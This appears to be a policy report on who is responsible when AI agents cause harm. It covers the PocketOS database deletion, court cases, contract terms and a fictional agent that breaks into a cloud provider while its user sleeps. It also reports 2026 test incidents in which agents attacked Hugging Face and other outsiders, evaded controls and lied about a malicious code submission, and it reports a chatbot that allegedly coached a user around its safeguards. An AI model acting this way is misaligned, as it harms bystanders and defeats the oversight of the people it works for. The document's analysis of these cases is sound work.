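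The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for this problem between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Awareness is a weak remedy, since people can know about a bias and still have it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are largely unable to perform the oversight they require. It also warns that these policies can make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame from the people who chose the systems to the people who operate them.

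A deployer can test how well its own supervisors catch errors. Suppose the practice plants 20 wrong orders among the agent's requests and the manager catches 12. The approval step then stops perhaps 60% of errors, although with such a small test the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If that leaves too much risk, the practice needs to tighten the agent's permissions or give it a different task.

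### The PocketOS deletion

Several companies could have prevented or limited the loss of PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes, when it tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live data.

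In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that people arrived to collect their rental cars the next morning, a Saturday, and the rental businesses had no record of them. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full.

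Crane blames Cursor and Railway. PocketOS had created the access token to manage web domains and, Crane writes, had no idea it could also delete data. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it did, but concedes that the process did not make clear which one to pick. Both say Railway's API deleted the data as soon as the agent sent the command. Abdelwahab adds that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway had documented that deletion through the API was immediate. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), its staff explained the difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

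| Party | Role | What it could have done | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model developer | Train the model to stop and ask when a login fails | Makes such deletions rarer, without ruling them out |
| Cursor | System provider | Block destructive commands with software outside the model | Prevents the deletion if the software recognises the command |
| Railway | Tool provider | Apply the 48-hour delay to every deletion | Makes the deletion reversible, whatever the agent does |
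| PocketOS | Deployer and user | Keep the token out of the agent's reach, and recent backups with another company | Prevents the deletion, or limits the loss to recent data |
| Rental businesses | Third parties | Keep their own list of upcoming bookings | Reduces the disruption |

Railway's precaution seems to offer the most protection for the effort. Railway had already built the delay for its website, could protect all its customers at once, and extended the delay to the programming interface within days. By Crane's own account, PocketOS was also at fault, because keeping a recent backup somewhere else was standard practice long before agents existed. The case against Cursor rests partly on its marketing. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems, and advertising a safeguard encourages customers to rely on it.

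Anthropic's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge. It had the most control over the model's tendency to guess, but it could not see the token or Railway's settings. Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession", which listed the rules it had broken, but this text is poor evidence of why the agent acted. According to IMDA's paper, a model's explanations are generated text and may not match the process that led to its decision.

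### How courts have divided responsibility

A customer who deals with one company can usually hold that company to what its AI system tells them. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

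In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission," held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts and did not consider whether a supplier shared the blame. A deployer in Air Canada's position would have to recover its loss from the supplier under their contract.

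In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, for discrimination on the basis of race, age and disability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software, and all of them had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

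US employment discrimination laws mainly target employers, and Workday was not hiring for itself. But in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to its software. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. The rulings suggest that a system provider takes on more responsibility when its product makes a customer's decisions than when it only stores the customer's data, though they did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated.

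Professionals who rely on AI have duties they can't pass on. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They stood by the decisions even after the other side and the judge could not find them. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but said lawyers must check that their filings are accurate. The case concerned professional discipline, so the judge had no reason to consider whether OpenAI also bore some blame.

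A Florida jury had to divide the blame for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. He reached for it with one foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

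In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), the claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed the driver, who had already settled with the claimants. The jury assigned the driver 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so a higher court may still change the result.

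The verdict shows that a user's serious mistake does not necessarily excuse the developer. A company that sells a system that nearly always works can expect some drivers to stop paying attention, and can design for it. Although the jury assigned the developer only a third of the fault, punitive damages brought the total it faced to about $243 million.

### Contracts that pass the risk down

Businesses can settle many of these questions in advance by contract. In an example from IMDA's paper, a company's agents buy goods all week, but its staff review the purchases only once a week. The company can negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, so that the contract fits its review schedule.

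Small customers usually accept standard terms without negotiating, and these tend to favour the company that wrote them. In its consumer terms of December 2024, for example, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy and to use human review where appropriate. It limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (2025) reports figures from the contract-rating company TermScout showing that 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability but only 38% limited the customer's. Lilian Edwards and colleagues examined the terms of a range of generative AI services in early 2023 for *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024) and found that providers presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, much like search engines, although their systems produce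 the content.

A cap on the provider's liability can leave the deployer with almost the whole loss. If the dental practice pays $200 a month and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the practice can recover at most $2,400. If a leak of patient files costs it $150,000, it would bear at least $147,600 itself. The cap also gives the provider less reason to spend money on preventing large losses, even though the provider may be the only one able to prevent them.

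IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain disclaimed responsibility, the whole burden would fall on end users. Some members asked whether, at some point, a company should no longer be able to escape liability by warning that something might go wrong. Singapore already restricts some disclaimers through its Unfair Contract Terms Act and consumer law. Contracts between companies also cannot take away the rights of third parties who never agreed to them. But a deployer that has accepted a low cap on the provider's liability may have to pay a third party in full and recover very little of it.

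### What a non-technical user can be expected to do

IMDA's group tested these ideas on an invented user, Alice, who has a personal assistant agent. She gives it access to an online document with her card details and a spending limit. Every time she sets a task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. One night she asks it to book a place in a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud provider's service is down, so the agent can't open the document and breaks into the provider's servers. Its recorded reasoning shows that it classed this as a high-impact action but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

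In its terms, the company made Alice responsible for everything the agent did and warned her that the agent might act unexpectedly. The warning was true, but she could hardly have acted on it except by staying awake to watch the agent or by not using it. The group proposed judging users of such products by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and questioned whether anyone could expect them to constantly monitor an agent sold for everyday tasks.

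By that standard, Alice did well. A reasonable user should state the task clearly, set a spending limit if the product offers one, heed specific warnings and stop an agent that is obviously misbehaving. Users who know more, or who have accepted a professional duty, as the lawyers in *Mata* had, should do more. But it makes little sense to expect Alice to understand what an access token can do when the founder of a software company misjudged one in April 2026. If an agent is safe only when its user understands such things, the company should not sell it to the general public.

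## What do researchers owe people outside their experiments?

In 2026, AI systems under test broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Unlike Alice, these organisations had not chosen to use an agent, and they did not know that anyone was running an experiment. The researchers had also switched off many of the safeguards that come with released products, to find out what the models could do without them.

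### The incidents of 2026

In July, agents taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and the intrusion reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI (2026) added in an update on 28 July that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four more services.

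Anthropic has described four incidents from its cybersecurity exercises, in which a model had to find hidden text on a fictional company's computers. The researchers had told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access and attacked real organisations. One model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. In October Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident, in which its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing.

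The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. Its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Semafor reports that it created fake accounts to urge a human developer to accept the code, then told people it had been an innocent mistake. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, but the people the agent contacted had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

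### How the three organisations responded

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign or first known incident | Late May, when a team saw agents using the internet without permission | January, but nobody noticed at the time | 25 July |
| Discovery | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23–24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | 28 July |
| Halt | Began stopping the runs on 19 July | Stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July | The activity ended on 28 July |
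| First public account | 21 July | 30 July | By 5 August |
| Main gap in oversight | Existing monitors did not cover these tests | Nobody had checked the internet connection | No purpose-built live monitoring |

OpenAI had about six weeks' warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know that agents had been leaving messages for one another. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. Four days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised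 only then that the attackers were its own agents.

Anthropic began looking through its old tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 runs, found three incidents and notified the three organisations on 27 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic could not reach one of them at first, and the other two had not noticed anything. The review had missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had a model examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

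Both companies changed their explanations. In July OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. By late August it also blamed the models' training, which had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and the design of the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents rarely gave up on those. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) as of security.

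Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure, since the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It withdrew this description in a later report, admitting that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also disclosed in the later report that another model had deleted an organisation's records, which it had not mentioned in the first.

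Anthropic attributes its early mistakes partly to wanting to disclose quickly. It was still right to publish early, because victims need to know what happened to their systems long before anyone can explain why. A first report can describe what happened without settling the causes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights that a community shares. Neither depends on the sale of a defective product, which helps the state because the main model was an internal prototype.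 (When a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly described the model as "released".)

Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that they were under strict control. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

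The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants the company to return money or property it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations, and it seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. The allegedly misleading statements could cost far more, because courts may count each one separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of deceptive communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

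*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) includes OpenAI's response to the lawsuit. The company said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misaligned activity. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further misalignment. It also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, that it takes misalignment seriously, and that it will keep working constructively with the attorney general's office to share information and promote strong, practical safety standards across the industry.

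The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but a common practice can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry had no radios either. That case concerned care at sea, not nuisance or unfair competition, but OpenAI's argument has the same weakness as the tugboat owners' defense. It also doesn't explain the alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27. Some of the missing incidents may have been minor events that never left OpenAI's network, and the court will need to know what each one involved.

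Even a complete victory for the state might bring Hugging Face little money. Restitution returns what a defendant improperly gained, and OpenAI did not gain from the hours Hugging Face's staff spent repairing the damage.

### Duties before, during and after a test

Researchers who isolate a system need to check that the isolation works. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built its exercises, misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed for months. Someone could have found the problem by trying to open an outside website from a test machine. OpenAI had checked its barrier, but its agents got through by exploiting previously unknown flaws. When the system under test is good at finding flaws, researchers need a second barrier that still holds if the first one fails. They should also give the system a way to stop. One of Anthropic's models attacked outsiders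 after trying and failing to abort its task.

Researchers should get permission from anyone whose systems a test may touch. Firms that test a company's security by trying to break in first get written permission that lists the systems they may attack. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the open internet, where nobody had given such permission. The same principle applies to tests that involve no hacking. Suppose a university lab tests the dental practice's purchasing agent on real suppliers' websites and cancels every order afterwards. A supplier may already have packed the goods or turned away another customer. The lab should ask suppliers for test accounts or build copies of their sites. If an agent needs the wider internet, the lab can let it read pages but block it from submitting anything.

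Somebody also has to watch while the test runs, because attacks on outsiders can be too rare for spot checks afterwards to catch reliably. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review contained such an attack, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But new monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. An alarm that goes off whenever a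 supposedly isolated machine contacts an outside address does not depend on interpreting the model's reasoning.

Researchers who learn that a test has reached an outsider should tell that outsider within hours, since somebody else could use a stolen password in the meantime. They should also help repair the damage. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it access to models for cyber defence. Anthropic also offered its victims help. Neither company's first account mentioned paying for the staff time the victims lost. Researchers who caused the damage should offer to pay for that time without waiting for a claim.

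Publishing incidents helps people beyond the known victims. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, which uncovered intrusions that the victims had missed. OpenAI was less open about another episode, in which its agents had written to outside websites. On 4 September 2026 independent researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had reportedly known about it for weeks. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of worrying behaviour.

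### Subjects and bystanders

The rules for medical research mainly protect the people who take part. The Common Rule, which governs most research on humans that the US government funds or conducts, requires ethics boards to weigh the risks to subjects against the expected benefits. Subjects are, roughly, living people whom researchers study by interacting with them or using their private information. Someone who is injured by an experiment but not studied in it may not count as a subject. The rule usually doesn't apply to a private AI company testing its own model.

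Such a board can miss effects on people outside the experiment. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether the volunteers would accept them. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on humans. The maintainers, who had spent their time reviewing the changes, disagreed and banned contributions from the university in 2021. AISI's agent treated an open-source developer in a similar way, although the researchers had not planned it.

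Some reviewers do consider bystanders. In 2017 an expert panel advised US research agencies not to infect volunteers with Zika for the time being, partly because the volunteers could infect their sexual partners and, through them, unborn children. US guidelines on genetic engineering require an institution's biosafety committee to include at least two outside members who represent the surrounding community. *The Menlo Report* (2012), sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, sets out ethical principles for computer research. It asks researchers to consider everyone whose systems or data their work may affect, but it is only guidance.

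AI labs could adopt the biosafety model. Before a test that might affect outsiders, a committee would review the barriers, monitoring and plan for notifying victims. Some of its members would have no stake in the result. The committee would need the power to stop a test, since a lab in a hurry could ignore advice. Most tests involve no dangerous tools, so the committee could skip those and spend its time on the others.

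The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as gathering data by testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A laboratory test that accidentally reaches the outside world does not fit that definition well.

### Reporting to the state

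California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. They have 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

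- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

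The attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, so only the last category might apply. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but lawyers could argue over whether they deceived the company or just found gaps in those controls. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report most of the 80 or more losses of control it acknowledged.

SB 53 also does little for the victims, because its reports go to the state in confidence and it doesn't require developers to warn an organisation that their model has attacked. California's data breach law may require notice to people whose personal information has leaked, but that duty falls on the business that held the data, so after an attack like the one in July, the victim could have to notify them.

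Other reporting rules leave gaps too. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and thousands of agents' posts on somebody's wiki don't clearly fit either category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting critical safety incidents and reporting them externally, but OpenAI wrote those rules itself.

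A better trigger for reporting would be unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, even if nobody is physically injured. European data protection law requires organisations to report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and Anthropic took about three days to tell the victims, so a three-day deadline is realistic.

### Do strict limits leave dangers undiscovered?

A test under tight restrictions can miss the dangers it is supposed to find. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models internet access and turns off some safety filters during tests to learn what the models could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI's later experiments support this reasoning. Its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when researchers added the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. If OpenAI had tested the models only with these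 protections, it might have judged them fairly harmless, even though anyone who stole the weights could run them without the protections.

Simulations can't fully replace live tests. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Researchers therefore can't be sure whether those models would attack a real company.

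In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox, almost certainly after catching it from a laboratory on the floor below. Research on the virus continued, but within a few years only two laboratories in the world officially held it. This made another accident less likely, but it also kept most scientists from working on the virus. Strict rules for AI tests could likewise leave the work to a few rich companies, which have a commercial interest in the results. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for secure test facilities that universities can use.

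But most of the measures missing in 2026 would have hidden very little about what the models could do. Watching a run and checking whether a machine can reach the internet do not change a model's capabilities. Researchers can also remove a model's filters and still contain it. Telling a model which systems it may attack makes a test slightly less realistic, but Anthropic thinks this alone would probably have kept its models off the internet.

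When an experiment requires a live target, researchers can look for volunteers. Many companies already pay hackers to find weaknesses in their systems, and some might agree to let an AI agent attack those systems if they had backups and staff standing by. A company cannot consent on behalf of its customers, though, so it should first replace their data with invented records.

### Releasing weights and agent code

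Once a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall them the way it could stop a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* notes that the safeguards of such models are also easier to remove. Researchers therefore have to do most of their safety work before they release weights, and assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they report that it still performed worse than o3, a model that OpenAI already offered without publishing its weights. Comparing this worst case with what people can already get is more informative than testing the model with its safeguards on. Researchers can also release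 a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 months before the largest one, which gave it time to look for misuse.

Researchers should release agent code with safe defaults, because many people will run it without changing the settings. A purchasing agent, for example, should come with a low spending limit, payments switched off until the user enables them, and no access to files outside its own folder. Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software during testing should tell the maker before they publish, as OpenAI did after its agents exploited one. Published test records can also harm the original victims again. Anthropic decided to release one lightly redacted transcript and withhold the others for now to protect the organisations involved.

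A research purpose is a poor defence if the code causes damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to spread across the early internet without doing harm. It copied itself far faster than he expected and disabled thousands of computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. It held that prosecutors had to prove he intentionally accessed computers without permission, but not that he intended to cause damage.

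Researchers are much less responsible when someone else deliberately puts their careful work to a harmful use. Openly available models also help potential victims, as when Hugging Face used open-source models to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done to it. The EU's new product liability rules partly reflect this by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects, so it has good reason to test the code first.

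## What do companies owe people who never chose to deal with the system?

In the IMDA working group's fictional story about Alice, after the break-in at the cloud provider, the agent accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Identity thieves use the leaked data to steal from some of those customers. The customers had chosen where to keep their files, but they had no dealings with Alice or with the company that sold her the assistant.

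### Why outsiders are a special case

Alice accepted some risk in exchange for a useful service. She could read the company's warning, set a spending limit and stop using the product. The people whose documents leaked got no benefit, saw no warning and could not opt out. They also have no contract to sue on, and they may never learn that an agent caused the leak.

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that liability should depend on whether people expose one another to similar risks. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so it seems fair that neither has to pay for an accident unless somebody was careless. A plane that crashes into a house is different, because the householder never put the pilot in similar danger. Alice's assistant is closer to the plane, because it exposes outsiders to risks that they mostly don't impose in return.

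Outsiders sometimes benefit from autonomous systems, as pedestrians do when a good self-driving car replaces a drunk driver. But lower average risk is a poor answer to someone injured by a fault the manufacturer could have fixed.

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft swerved across a road and hit another car, killing a woman in it. The California Supreme Court allowed the victims in the second car to sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a car and choose between brands.

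A disclaimer, damages cap or arbitration clause in the user's terms cannot take away an outsider's claim, but the terms can still hurt outsiders. Because they make Alice responsible for the agent's actions, the company may tell the victims to seek compensation from her, and she could not pay hundreds of identity theft victims.

### Injury, lost money and leaked data

Courts readily recognise a duty to avoid physically injuring strangers. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a friend bought a woman a bottle of ginger beer that allegedly contained a decomposing snail, and she fell ill after drinking it. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care even though they had no contract, because it should have had the eventual drinker in mind. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is in a similar position.

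Purely financial loss is much harder to recover. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors in Birmingham carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on four more batches it would have made during the power cut. In 2019 the California Supreme Court similarly held that local businesses could not sue in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles.

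Judges worry that such claims would have no natural limit. Suppose Alice's agent takes the cloud provider offline for a day. Every shop that stores its price list there loses sales, and so do the shops' suppliers. These losses are all foreseeable, and together they could be thousands of times the price of the agent.

Leaked data falls between the two. European data protection law lets anyone claim compensation for a breach of its rules, including compensation for distress. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough for a claim. Singapore's highest court decided in 2022 that emotional distress counts under the country's data protection law but that loss of control over one's data alone does not. American federal courts require a concrete harm. The owners of the leaked documents could therefore have a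 claim in Germany as soon as they reasonably feared fraud, but elsewhere they might have to wait until the fraud happened.

### A duty to the world at large

IMDA's group generally agreed that harm to outsiders was foreseeable in Alice's case. It was less sure about proximity, which requires a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the company and the person harmed. Even if the company behind the assistant was best placed to stop the agent, a duty to everyone the agent might harm would amount to a duty to the world at large. The company could not know who might bring a claim, and one flaw might produce millions of claimants.

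The group also considered the reply that companies already have the public in mind, because they intend these products for use on a huge scale and people expect them to keep fixing security holes. Some members added that an actor with more control over where and how an agent runs is closer to the agent's potential victims.

The reply seems right but incomplete. Carmakers owe a duty to every road user without knowing who they are, and this has not made their liability unlimited, because a car can only hit people who are near it. An agent has no such physical limit. A court could set a legal one by confining the duty to people whose data, accounts or property the system handles or can reach, and to harm that comes directly from that access. The owners of the leaked documents would then have a claim, but a shop that lost a day's sales would not. This limit would be somewhat arbitrary in borderline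 cases, as the rule about the power cable is.

The group also asked whether businesses should protect themselves against agents, for example with tests that block automated visitors. A cloud provider whose customers routinely send agents to its servers could reasonably do this, but its customers could not.

### When the user is the danger

A person who sees a stranger about to step off a pier generally has no legal duty to shout. The law also does not usually require people to stop somebody else from committing a crime. The main exception is when they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim.

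In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her family, and about two months later he killed her.

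In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if that means breaking confidentiality. The court limited this duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The court found that the county had no duty to warn because the offender had not threatened an identifiable victim.

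### The suits against OpenAI

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 37 claims over the shooting by early September. British Columbia's government sued later that month.

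Complaints quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) accuse OpenAI of knowing enough to call the police and making a "conscious decision" not to. One complaint alleges that the company rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police. OpenAI replies that its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Altman has since written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

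The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT made the danger worse. The magazine Mother Jones reported that it advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and that it suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says the chatbot refused more than 1,800 of her requests and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. These figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but so many refusals are also a good reason to look closely at a user.

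OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. In September it argued that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In a filing made public on 7 December, it also denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not yet decided whether the suits can go ahead. On 3 December she ordered the release of most of the chat logs, which OpenAI had wanted to keep sealed.

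OpenAI made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A survivor of the attack sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

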